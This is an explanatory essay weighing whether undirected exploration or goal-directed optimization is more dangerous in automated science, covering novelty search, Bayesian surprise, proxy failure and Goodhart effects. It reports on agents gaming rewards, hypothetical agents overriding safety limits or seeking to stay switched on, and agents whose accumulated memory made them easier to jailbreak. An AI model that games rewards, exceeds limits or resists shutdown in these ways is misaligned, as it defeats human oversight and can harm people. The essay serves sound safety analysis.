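# Is undirected exploration more or less dangerous than goal-directed optimization in science?

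## What makes a scientific search directed or undirected

Automated search in science uses software, sometimes with laboratory robots, to decide which molecules, materials, hypotheses or experiments to try next. In goal-directed optimization, people set a target in advance, such as how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, and the software looks for whatever scores highest on it. Undirected exploration has no target outcome, and the software usually scores results by how new, surprising or informative they are. Both kinds of search can go wrong, and researchers disagree about which is more dangerous.

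Suppose a laboratory has a robot that mixes and tests reagents, and a program that controls the robot. Someone tells the program to find the strongest binder to a certain protein. The program can judge compounds only by the reading from a binding test. That reading is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the researchers want, which is perhaps a medicine. Some compounds stick to almost every protein, and others look like binders only because they glow at the wavelength the detector reads. Filling the list with such compounds is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers did not intend. Even if the search succeeds completely, the strongest binder may be a poison, because the protein may be one that people need to breathe.

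Now suppose the instruction is "show me something new". It sets no target, so the target can't be wrong, but it also excludes nothing. A harmless blue dye, a toxic vapour and an explosive all satisfy the instruction, provided they are new to the laboratory. So do thousands of brown mixtures that differ only slightly in shade, and the program might spend a year on those.

### Fixed targets and moving ones

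The first instruction has a simple mathematical form. Let $X$ be the set of candidates and let $f(x)$ be the score of candidate $x$. The search looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in X} f(x),$$

the candidate with the highest score. If three compounds have binding scores of 4, 7 and 9, the answer is the third, and nothing else about the compounds enters the calculation. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this directed search: people define a formal objective that reflects the outcome they want, and an algorithm optimizes it. The function $f$ stays the same throughout, so a compound that scores 9 on the first day scores 9 on the last. Such a search may still explore. Early on it has to try unpromising compounds to learn where the high scores lie, but this exploring is only a means to a higher $f$.

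Undirected rewards depend on what the searcher has already seen or already believes, and so the same result usually earns less the second time. The simplest of them is a novelty score. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, score a new result $x$ by its average distance from the $k$ most similar results on record:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest earlier result, and "dist" is whatever measure of difference the experimenter chooses. Suppose the laboratory records only melting points, has recorded 50, 52, 55 and 90 degrees so far, and sets $k$ to 3. A new compound that melts at 54 degrees is 1, 2 and 4 degrees from its nearest neighbours, so it gets a score of about 2.3. A compound that melts at 120 degrees gets a score of about 54. Once the record holds several compounds that melt near 120 degrees, the next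 one scores almost nothing. An agent rewarded this way is a novelty-seeking agent.

Bayesian surprise measures a change of belief. The searcher starts with probabilities over a set of hypotheses $M$, sees data $D$, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' theorem. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define the surprise as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the beliefs after and before:

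$$S(D) = \sum_{M} P(M \mid D)\,\log_2 \frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M)}$$

Suppose the program assigns a 50 per cent probability to a compound blocking an enzyme. It runs a test that is right nine times in ten, and the result is positive. The probability rises to 90 per cent, and the surprise is $0.9\log_2 1.8 + 0.1\log_2 0.2$, or about 0.53 bits. A strange reading can have zero surprise in this sense. If a power cut garbles the reading, and this was equally unlikely whether or not the compound blocks the enzyme, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

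*Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) defines novelty by comparing a result with the searcher's memory, and surprise by comparing it with the searcher's expectations. A familiar dye is surprising but not novel when it appears in a reaction that should produce no dye, while yet another unseen shade of sludge is novel but not surprising. Itti and Baldi point out that a shower of randomly coloured pixels soon stops being surprising, because an observer quickly learns that there is nothing more to learn. A novelty score that compared the raw images would go on rewarding every frame. Bayesian surprise can miss rare anomalies that matter, according to *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), because each new observation changes beliefs less as data accumulate. In a laboratory, some of those anomalies would be warnings. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*,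 already use Bayesian surprise to reward a language model for testing hypotheses whose results overturn its expectations.

Surprise is available only after an experiment. To choose the experiment, a program needs a forecast, and expected information gain supplies one. The idea goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley, whose 1956 paper *Optimal experimental design* (2024) credits with the criterion. Let $\theta$ be the unknown quantity, $\xi$ the design of the experiment and $y$ its outcome. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, write the quantity as

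$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta \mid y, \xi)]\,\big],$$

where $H$ is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula gives the uncertainty before the experiment minus the uncertainty that will probably remain after it. With even odds on the enzyme question, the program starts with one bit of uncertainty. The test that is right nine times in ten will leave about 0.47 bits whichever way it comes out, so its expected gain is 0.53 bits. A test no better than a coin toss has an expected gain of zero, and the program picks the first.

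The two figures of 0.53 agree because expected information gain equals the average Bayesian surprise over all the outcomes the experiment might have. For a single outcome, information gain and surprise can differ. If a result lowers the searcher's confidence in a belief from 90 per cent to 50, the searcher becomes less certain by about 0.53 bits, although the surprise is 0.74 bits.

In theoretical work on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, this criterion yields the knowledge-seeking agent, an idealized agent that aims only to learn as much as possible about its environment. Other learning agents have to divide their time between exploring and using what they know to earn reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't face this trade-off and can simply explore.

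Unlike all of these, blind random sampling draws each recipe from a fixed list and makes no use of earlier results. If 99 recipes in 100 make brown sludge, it makes sludge 99 per cent of the time for as long as it runs. A novelty search records the sludge, earns little reward for making more, and builds its next attempts on recipes that gave different results. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) reports that novelty search tends towards covering possible behaviours evenly, which is very different from covering recipes evenly. This makes a large difference to safety because, where harmful outcomes are rare and distinctive, a working novelty search should reach them sooner than blind sampling would.

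### Why researchers gave up the objective

Novelty search grew out of a practical problem in evolutionary computation, a field that breeds computer programs by repeated mutation and selection. Designers normally select the candidates closest to the goal, but the path to a difficult goal often leads away from it at first. Lehman and Stanley use the example of the woven finger trap, which tightens when the victim pulls and loosens only when the fingers move further in. A search that rewards visible progress discards that first correct move. They call such problems deceptive, and they use "stepping stones" for the intermediate results that an objective fails to reward. The more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to identify the stepping stones in advance. They proposed ignoring the goal and keeping anything that behaved differently from what had come before. A simulated walking robot would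 earn a reward for falling over in a new way, and once it had used up the easy ways of falling, the next new behavior would be staying upright for a while.

They tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the network over up to 250,000 trials. One version of the algorithm selected robots by how close to the exit they finished. The novelty version selected them by how far their finishing points were from those of other robots, without any information about where the exit was. A control version selected at random. The three versions were otherwise identical. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

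| Maze | Runs of each method | Novelty | Closeness to exit | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard, with dead ends near the exit | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | – |

In the medium maze, the novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while the search that aimed at the exit needed 56,000. In the hard maze, aiming at the exit did no better than selecting at random, because robots collected in dead ends that were close to the exit in a straight line.

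The bottom row shows the results with two walls removed, where a robot could wander off into empty space and every new place it reached counted as a new result. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and its lead over the other method's two successes was not statistically significant. Lehman and Stanley conclude that novelty search works best where the environment limits what can happen. They built the hard maze to be deceptive, so the 39 successes there show that a search without a target can reach a difficult place when an objective would mislead, but they are little evidence of how often objectives mislead in chemistry or biology.

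### What an undirected search still optimizes

A search is undirected when nobody has chosen its outcome, though it may still optimize intensely. The robots in the maze had no destination, but their algorithm optimized as intensely as the goal-directed one. Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search is not a random walk, since it "explicitly maximizes novelty". Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, go further and say such searches have "meta-objectives", which are to spread widely across the space and to leave no large holes in it. These conflict, so a designer has to trade one for the other.

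Novelty search also depends on someone's choice of which differences count, and a poor choice spoils the search much as a poor proxy spoils an optimization. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, so that robots in opposite corners could look identical, success in the hard maze fell from 39 of 40 runs to 11. Specification gaming can also occur without a goal. In an example from Doncieux and colleagues, the score records the direction a robot faces at the end, so a robot can produce every possible result by turning on the spot.

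Searchers who use information gain must similarly choose which quantity, $\theta$, to learn about. Rainforth and colleagues note that $\theta$ can be almost any quantity, including the location of a function's maximum. A program that seeks information about which compound binds most strongly is effectively a goal-directed search. The search becomes undirected only as $\theta$ broadens towards how the whole system behaves. Even then, the forecast of information gain depends on the searcher's model of the experiment, so a kind of accident that the model omits has no effect on the choice of design.

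Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the experimenter hopes for from the "explicit incentives" that drive the search. In a directed search, the incentive is usually a direct translation of the hope, and the danger is that the translation is wrong. In an open-ended search, the incentive is closer to a guess, for example that rewarding novelty will eventually produce something useful and safe. They suspect that this looser link between hope and incentive is harder to control.

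"Open-ended" has a narrower meaning than "undirected". *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines an open-ended system as one whose products keep being new to an observer and are also learnable, meaning that studying earlier products makes later ones easier to predict. A television that shows pure static is not open-ended once the observer has learned the statistics of static. Nor is one that jumps at random between unrelated channels, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next.

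### Findings and conduct, rankings and plans

Much of the argument about danger goes wrong because people compare different harms. A hazardous finding is a substance, organism, method or fact that a search turns up and that could cause serious harm, such as a poison or the recipe for an explosive. Hazardous conduct is harmful action by the searching agent itself, whatever it finds. An agent that looks only for harmless dyes might still start a fire by overriding a temperature limit to see what happens. Secrecy and screening help against hazardous findings but would not prevent the fire.

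How much a search can do in the world depends on what its designers have connected it to. A program that ranks candidates only outputs a list, and people decide what to make. Its findings may be very harmful, but it has almost no opportunity for misconduct. An agent that plans actions in the world chooses steps for their expected effect on its reward, and those steps may include ordering chemicals, running code or altering the equipment. A further worry is that such an agent will pursue instrumental subgoals, which are things that help with almost any aim, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. A curiosity-driven chemistry robot falls between the two, since it handles real liquids but chooses only among the mixtures its builders allow. Hughes and colleagues draw much the same distinction when they warn that the creations of an undirected system could be dual-use, meaning open to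 both good and harmful purposes, and that the danger is "magnified" when the system acts immediately in an environment.

There are three main views on which kind of search is more dangerous. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that undirected exploration is, because a drive for novelty leads to results that nobody can foresee and so nobody can check in advance. The opposing view, which Ecoffet and colleagues trace to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, is that goal-directed optimization is more dangerous, because a powerful agent with a slightly wrong objective may have reason to take extreme measures to achieve it. The third view is that a drive to learn is safer than a drive to achieve, because a knowledge-seeking agent does not need what *AIXIjs* (2017) calls "arbitrary reward signals" and so has no human-set score to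 misread or manipulate.

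## The case that undirected exploration is more dangerous

When a search has a fixed target, people can ask beforehand whether the target is dangerous. For example, a chemist looking for the strongest binder to a certain protein can look up what that protein does in the body. A search for something new has no such target to check. Critics of undirected exploration therefore argue that designers have little control over what it produces, and that safety checks on it go out of date.

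### Why designers have only indirect influence

Ecoffet and colleagues describe two ways a search can depart from what its designer wanted. First, the explicit incentives that drive the algorithm, such as a novelty score, may not match the ideal objective, which is what the designer hopes for and normally includes an unspoken wish that nobody gets hurt. Second, if the search produces agents that can learn, those agents develop drives of their own, called agent incentives, which may not match the algorithm's incentives.

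Their example is biological evolution, which they treat as if someone had set it up to create a beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive in evolution is only to survive and reproduce, yet human intelligence was among the results. Humans act on drives such as hunger and sexual desire rather than trying to have as many descendants as possible. In the ancestral environment these drives usually led to survival and reproduction, but modern conditions have weakened the connection. In rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does, and birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children. A designer who had tested early humans would have found that hunger kept them alive, but would have learned little about its effects when food is abundant.

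The first gap is usually wider in an open-ended search than in a directed one. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules under which other people invent things but doesn't choose the inventions.

They also offer a more hopeful reading of the evolution example, in which nearly everything of moral worth in human life, including love, justice and creativity, exists because people pursue ends other than reproduction. Creatures that pursued only reproduction would have discarded all of it as inefficient. The gap between explicit incentives and agent incentives is therefore a loss of control, which may or may not be a harm. Whether another such search would turn out as well depends on unsettled questions, such as how likely evolution was to produce creatures with anything like human morality. Evolution is also a single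 case, and the people judging the result are among its products.

Many scientific searches don't have the third level. In a novelty search over molecules, the designer has hopes and the algorithm rewards novelty, but the molecules have no drives, so the argument is only about hazardous findings. Agent incentives become relevant if the search designs new AI systems, or if the program running the experiments keeps learning while it runs them.

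Ecoffet and colleagues also compare two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and restricts what they may tell each other. The controlled society would probably make slow progress. The free one might discover better methods of making biological or nuclear weapons, and everyone would know about them. They use the comparison to show that it is unclear which arrangement gives the most benefit for the least risk.

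However, the two societies differ both in who chooses the topics and in who hears the results, and much of the danger in the free society comes from sharing results. A third society, in which scientists choose their own topics but reviewers screen the results before publication, would keep most of the exploration and lose some of the danger. The central agency might also choose to develop a weapon. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the risk of open publication than for the risk of undirected research.

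How much the indirectness matters depends on how predictable these systems are at a coarse level, and the evidence from biology is mixed. People bred wolves into dogs, and experimenters bred tame foxes in only about 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape the products of an open-ended process later. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage without affecting the pest, and the "killer bees" of the Americas came from an attempt to produce more honey. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a direct test: run an open-ended search for a while, copy it, continue the copies with different random numbers, and measure how far apart they end up. If the copies end up in similar places, the search is more predictable than it seems. Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) had earlier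 left open whether searches without an explicit objective raise different safety problems from ordinary machine learning.

### Safety checks that go out of date

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) present this worry as a formal argument in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, a position paper that reports no experiments of its own. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the paper for 2026 under the title *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*.

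The argument uses the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues, which requires a system's products to be both novel and learnable. Let $A_t$ be the product, or "artifact", that the system makes at step $t$. It could be a molecule, a theory or a program. Let $M_t$ be the model that an observer uses to predict later artifacts after seeing everything up to step $t$, and let $L_t(s)$ be the model's expected loss at step $s$, which measures how badly it will predict the artifact made then. The system is novel if, for every step $t$ and every later step $s$, there is a still later step $u$ with

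$$L_t(u) > L_t(s).$$

If the observer stops learning at step $t$, then for any future artifact there is a later one that the observer will predict less well. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who knows only Newtonian mechanics and would find Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism hard to predict, and quantum mechanics harder.

A common choice of loss is cross-entropy, which is higher when the observer gave the actual artifact a lower probability. The loss is 2 bits for an artifact the observer gave a probability of 1 in 4, and 10 bits for one it gave 1 in 1,024. So a novel system will always go on to produce an artifact that the observer now considers less likely. Sheth and colleagues imagine a system that makes scientific discoveries, including the recipe for a dangerous new virus. The people who start the system can't foresee that discovery, so they can't assess it in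 advance.

The next step concerns safety certification, meaning a judgement that the system is safe enough to run. Let $R(A \mid M_t)$ be the risk of artifact $A$ as estimated with the observer's knowledge at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest risk that people will accept. Certification fails if, for some future step $s$ and some later step $u$,

$$R(A_s \mid M_t) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{but} \quad R(A_u \mid M_t) > \varepsilon.$$

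The observer judges the artifacts at steps $s$ and $u$ with the same knowledge, but only the one at step $s$ is safe enough.

Suppose a novelty-seeking program has made 100 products, all from families of compounds that chemists know well. The observer thinks that a product from a familiar family has a 0.1 per cent chance of being dangerously toxic, and one from an unfamiliar family a 5 per cent chance. The laboratory accepts risks of up to 1 per cent. At step 100 the observer is 99 per cent sure that the next product will come from a familiar family, so its risk is

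$$0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 5\% \approx 0.15\%,$$

and the laboratory certifies the program as safe. But familiar families earn less and less novelty reward. By step 1,000, the observer expects only a 10 per cent chance of a familiar product, and the risk is

$$0.10 \times 0.1\% + 0.90 \times 5\% \approx 4.5\%.$$

The certificate from step 100 no longer holds, although nobody made a mistake in issuing it and the program has not malfunctioned.

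Sheth and colleagues give several reasons to expect such lapses in open-ended systems. A system's goals may change as it develops, so a test of those goals applies only to the system as it was when tested. Components that are harmless separately may do harm together, as when competition pushes well-meaning agents into hurting one another. Small changes also affect everything that follows, so investigators who alter one starting condition and rerun the system can't isolate its effect. Sheth and colleagues list specification gaming and poor performance in unfamiliar conditions as the typical failures of systems with fixed objectives, and drifting values and cascading errors as those of open-ended systems.

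This argument depends partly on the definition of safety. Engineers often define a safety failure as a departure from what the system was meant to do, but an open-ended system has no specified output to depart from. Sheth and colleagues therefore define safety as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks. By this definition, a system whose behavior nobody can predict is less safe even if it never hurts anyone. That may be a sensible rule for deciding what to switch on, but it doesn't settle which kind of search does more harm, because it treats unpredictability itself as a safety problem.

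### Unpredictable and harmful are different things

Concluding that novelty is dangerous requires an assumption about what the unfamiliar things are like. In the laboratory example, the risk rose because the observer thought unfamiliar compounds were fifty times as likely to be toxic as familiar ones. If both had a 0.1 per cent chance of being toxic, the risk at step 1,000 would still be 0.1 per cent, though the products would be just as hard to predict. Mixing food colourings can produce surprising results for years without poisoning anyone, while a search for the deadliest nerve agent is dangerous even though people know what it will find. Sheth and colleagues accept that a loss of alignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. Their formulas describe how a certificate can lapse, but showing that it will lapse requires facts about the particular system.

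The novelty condition requires only that the loss keep rising, even if it never passes a ceiling. Average losses of 1 bit, 1.5 bits, 1.75 bits and so on, approaching 2 bits without reaching it, would satisfy the condition forever. But the condition is still hard to meet, because it applies without end and real systems run out of surprises. Hughes and colleagues report that the novelty of AdA, an agent that learns to play games in a simulated three-dimensional world, starts to level off after about a month of training. An accident could happen within a month, but the formula makes one inevitable only in an idealized system.

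Learnability, the other half of the definition, makes the problem easier. It requires that a longer record improve predictions of the same future artifact:

$$L_s(u) < L_t(u) \quad \text{whenever } t < s < u.$$

An observer at step 900 therefore predicts the product of step 1,000 better than an observer at step 100 could. If the laboratory has tested the products along the way, it will also have a good idea by then of whether unfamiliar families are toxic one time in twenty or one time in a thousand, and it can renew the certificate or stop the program. Sheth and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation for this reason. But somebody has to make the early unfamiliar products before anyone can test them, and one of those may do the harm. Predictions that are better on average may also still leave large blind spots. Hughes and colleagues mention that researchers found strategies, simple enough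 for amateurs to learn, that beat copies of AlphaZero, a superhuman program for the board game Go. This weakness remained after people had studied such programs closely for years.

### Whether a fixed reward makes behaviour predictable

Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the reward helps people predict what an agent will do. A trained agent is more likely to do things that score highly than things that score badly, but this helps only if people know which behaviours score highly. Lehman recounts how Karl Sims, a pioneer of simulated evolution, rewarded virtual creatures for moving forward and hoped that they would learn to walk. Instead, they evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over or somersaulted forward. It was much harder to predict how the creatures would score well than that they would, and in Lehman's account experimenters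 usually understand such results only in hindsight. So a fixed reward makes behaviour predictable to the extent that the agent doesn't game it.

Even without gaming, a fixed reward can produce endless surprises. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as an open-ended system, although its only aim was to win at Go. During training it kept finding strategies that human experts didn't expect and could later learn from. Because it was rewarded for winning, the outcome of a game was easy to predict even though its moves were not. Sheth and colleagues use the same definition of open-endedness but also describe open-ended AI as having no fixed objective, which doesn't follow from the definition. One of their own examples is FunSearch, which evolves computer programs and scores each one against a fixed measure. It needed about a million iterations to discover a new method of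 packing items into bins.

The formal argument applies to any system whose products keep surprising people, including a goal-directed search that keeps finding unexpected solutions. But undirected exploration rewards novelty itself, so its surprises are intended and will tend to continue for as long as the search works, whereas a goal-directed search may settle on a solution and stop producing surprises.

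Agents can also become less safe without being rewarded for novelty. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this work, but only 54.4 per cent with the strategies in its memory. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The underlying language model had not changed, and the agent's task throughout was to solve the software problems. The initial safety results no longer held because the agent had accumulated experience, which both goal-directed and undirected agents do.

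### The trade-off between speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues also claim that an open-ended system can't have speed, novelty and safety all at once. Speed is the rate at which it produces artifacts, novelty is how original they are, and safety is staying within set limits and avoiding harmful results. They first wrote that optimizing two of these often compromises the third, and in the revised version of the paper they hold that it necessarily does. They want designers to state the balance they have chosen, but they don't want a general limit on creativity. A system for games or art might put novelty first. Drug discovery would need slower and more cautious exploration, and a self-driving car would need speed and reliability, even if that meant less novelty. Their evidence is the OpenClaw agent, whose catalogue of add-on skills grew faster than the security checks on them.

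They offer no proof, but one plausible mechanism is that checking takes time. Suppose a laboratory's toxicologists can check 50 products a day if the products resemble ones they know, but only 5 a day if they don't. A search that makes 50 unfamiliar products a day leaves 45 unchecked. The laboratory can slow the search down, restrict it to familiar products, or accept that some products will go unchecked.

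The trade-off in this example exists only because the capacity for checking is fixed. With ten times as many toxicologists, or a test that works ten times as fast, the laboratory could check all 50 unfamiliar products and sacrifice only money. A badly designed system might also improve in all three respects at once. The trade-off is therefore not inevitable, though it seems to occur often. A goal-directed search that delivered the same 50 products would also create the same backlog. Undirected exploration makes the backlog worse mainly because its reward favours the products that take longest to check.

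### Objections from the defenders of open-endedness

One opposing view that Sheth and colleagues discuss is that groups of agents in an open-ended system may develop cooperative habits, so that safety emerges without anyone imposing it. They reply that cooperation in controlled experiments may not survive long runs with weak constraints, where the same group dynamics can amplify failures. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, go further and try to prove that safety must decline in groups of AI agents that learn only from one another. Their argument covers only groups with no outside correction, and it assumes that safe behaviours which rarely appear in the training data fade away. In their 20-round experiments, the agents became easier to trick into giving harmful answers. Neither side has evidence from a long-running scientific system under normal human supervision.

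Open-ended search can also make other systems safer, because it is good at finding flaws that nobody thought to look for. Lehman describes a search for diverse images that found, in a single run, a set that an image-recognition network confidently misidentified. Other researchers used novelty search to look for hidden behaviours in a robot's navigation system and in the controller for a car's door locks. Sheth and colleagues accept this as an important argument for open-ended methods, but answer that the ability to find unforeseen things also makes such systems hard to predict as they develop beyond the conditions in which people tested them. Both points can be true. The uses Lehman describes are among the safer ones, because the search explores a simulation or a set of images and its discoveries go to the people who can repair the fault.

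A more pessimistic objection is that nobody can effectively constrain an open-ended system, so safety measures will either fail or remove what makes the system useful. Some critics add that too much caution would delay valuable discoveries. Sheth and colleagues reply that they are asking for early safety analysis, and that finding problems early might prevent excessive regulation later. This answers the complaint about delay but not the claim that constraints won't work. If that claim is right, the case against running such systems becomes stronger.

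Hughes and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, make the most developed case for going ahead with open-ended AI. They argue that any AI able to outperform people across a wide range of tasks must be open-ended, because people themselves keep producing new knowledge without a fixed end. In their view, training on ever more existing text is unlikely to provide this ability, since a system has to form hypotheses, test them and choose what to learn next based on what it has already found. They also think open-endedness can make AI safer. Societies have managed increasingly capable people by inventing new norms and institutions, and Hughes and colleagues expect that managing superhuman AI will require the same continual invention. If they are right, avoiding open-ended systems would reduce the number of dangerous surprises but also leave society with fewer remedies.

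They think the risks won't go away without deliberate effort. They note that open-ended systems often have no objective that people could adjust, and become more unpredictable "by design". They want people to be able to steer these systems, and the systems to alert people to unexpected and important results. They also ask governments to be ready to change rules quickly, before harmful inventions become entrenched. They describe these as minimum requirements and think nobody should try to build a powerful open-ended system that doesn't meet them.

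Their main reason for optimism is that safety and usefulness require much of the same work. A system whose discoveries nobody could understand would be unsafe because people couldn't supervise it. They also couldn't learn from it, so it would be useless to them and, by the definition, no longer open-ended for human observers. A system left to itself might also end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins, so its owners have a practical reason to learn how to guide it.

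This argument gives developers a reason to avoid incomprehensible results, but not to avoid dangerous ones that people can understand, such as a clear recipe for a poison, which some people would find useful. The definition also offers little protection, because a system that people can no longer follow stops being open-ended for them but keeps running. Hughes and colleagues themselves note that a superhuman AI with a better memory might keep finding its own products novel and learnable long after people had lost track, and they conclude that the human observer's judgement has to take priority.

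One proposal for handling problems that nobody can foresee is to make safety arrangements "anti-fragile", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for things that grow stronger under stress. People would monitor the system, respond quickly to each new failure and use it to improve their defences. This suits an undirected search whose failures are frequent and small, such as a ruined batch or a damaged instrument. But it only works if people survive each failure and can repair the damage, and a novelty score doesn't distinguish reversible mistakes from irreversible ones.

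## The case that goal-directed optimization is more dangerous

One reason to think goal-directed optimization is more dangerous is that a strong search tends to settle on results that exploit flaws in its target. People can inspect a fixed target before the search begins, but they rarely find every flaw. This argument applies to any program that picks the highest score. A separate argument, that agents will pursue instrumental subgoals such as staying switched on, applies only to agents that make plans. People often conflate the two, although they rest on different assumptions.

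### Pressure on a proxy

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 compounds. Each has a true value $V$, which is how good a medicine it would make, but the laboratory sees only a test reading $U$, which includes an error $X$:

$$U = V + X$$

Let $V$ and $X$ be independent, and let each follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The readings then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the highest reading will be about $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$. Since value and error vary equally, each makes up half of a high reading on average:

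$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

The winning compound therefore has a true value of about 2.3, and the rest of its score is error.

This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls cases like this "regressional", meaning that the proxy is only an imperfect guide to the goal. The researchers will be disappointed when they retest the compound, but it is still far better than a random one. Testing more compounds also still helps, since the best of a million would have a reading of about 6.9 and a true value of about 3.4.

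Searching harder stops helping if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $1/x^2$, perhaps because a few compounds glow at the wavelength the detector reads. One compound in 100 then has an error above 10. Among 1,000 compounds, the largest error is usually above 25, while the largest true value is still only about 3. The winner is almost always the compound with the largest error, and it is barely better than one picked at random. Testing a million compounds would make the winning reading much higher without finding a better compound.

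*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for error that is independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value returns to its level without selection as the required score keeps rising. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no ceiling, the average true value rises without limit.

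The worst outcome so far is a useless compound, despite the word "catastrophic". Selection does harm only if bad compounds tend to have high readings. Suppose 1 compound in 100 is sticky, meaning that it clings to almost every protein, which adds 8 to its reading on average. Sticky compounds are also poisonous, which lowers their true value by 4. If the laboratory tests 10 compounds and picks the one with the highest reading, probably none will be sticky, and the average true value of its pick is about 0.7. If it tests 1,000, about ten will be sticky, and one of those will have the highest reading about 19 times in 20. The average true value of the pick then falls to about −2.6, much worse than choosing at random. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of failure "extremal", because optimization pushes the search into a region where the proxy no longer follows the goal. It warns that weak optimization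 may give no sign of the problem.

How common such cases are depends on how error and value are related. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the two are independent and find that the nature of the effect stays the same when both have light tails. This offers limited reassurance, because in the sticky example the winner's true value becomes positive again only after the laboratory has tested several billion compounds. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes the worst case, in which the largest errors belong to the worst candidates and more optimization makes the result worse without limit.

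### Evidence from language models

Most of the evidence on how far proxies fail comes from training language models. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, train a "reward model" to predict their choices, and then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues studied this process using a fixed reward model in place of people, so that they knew the true score as well as the proxy. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the true score at first rose with the square root of the distance that training had moved the model from its original behaviour, but stalled or fell beyond a certain distance.

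Independent, light-tailed error should let true value keep rising, so the fall suggests another cause. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models. One reward model scored 16,000 answers written by a language model, and the scores looked roughly like a bell curve. They think that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value, which would make the sticky compounds a better illustration of the problem than the glowing ones.

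Aouad and colleagues ask how far a developer can safely optimize with a given amount of data. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the distance that training moves the model, $M$ is the number of comparisons people have supplied, and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given question. The formula has the same form as the first example, because the best of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution is roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit and may start to exploit errors. Data raise the limit very slowly. Ignoring the constants, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take about a trillion. In their experiments, a large reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons to train smaller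 ones, and the square-root law accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that generate several answers and select among them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), however, argues that an imperfect proxy can produce several different curves. If a test reads exactly 3 units too high for every compound, it still ranks them correctly, and no amount of selection will do harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the same candidates that optimization favours. In a laboratory, researchers could check this by retesting a sample of the high scorers with a different instrument.

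### From bad choices to catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that as agents become more capable, failures much larger than a poisonous compound at the top of a list become likely. It studies agents whose reward depends only on outcomes and gives conditions under which virtually any fixed reward of this kind leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. To avoid this, people would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

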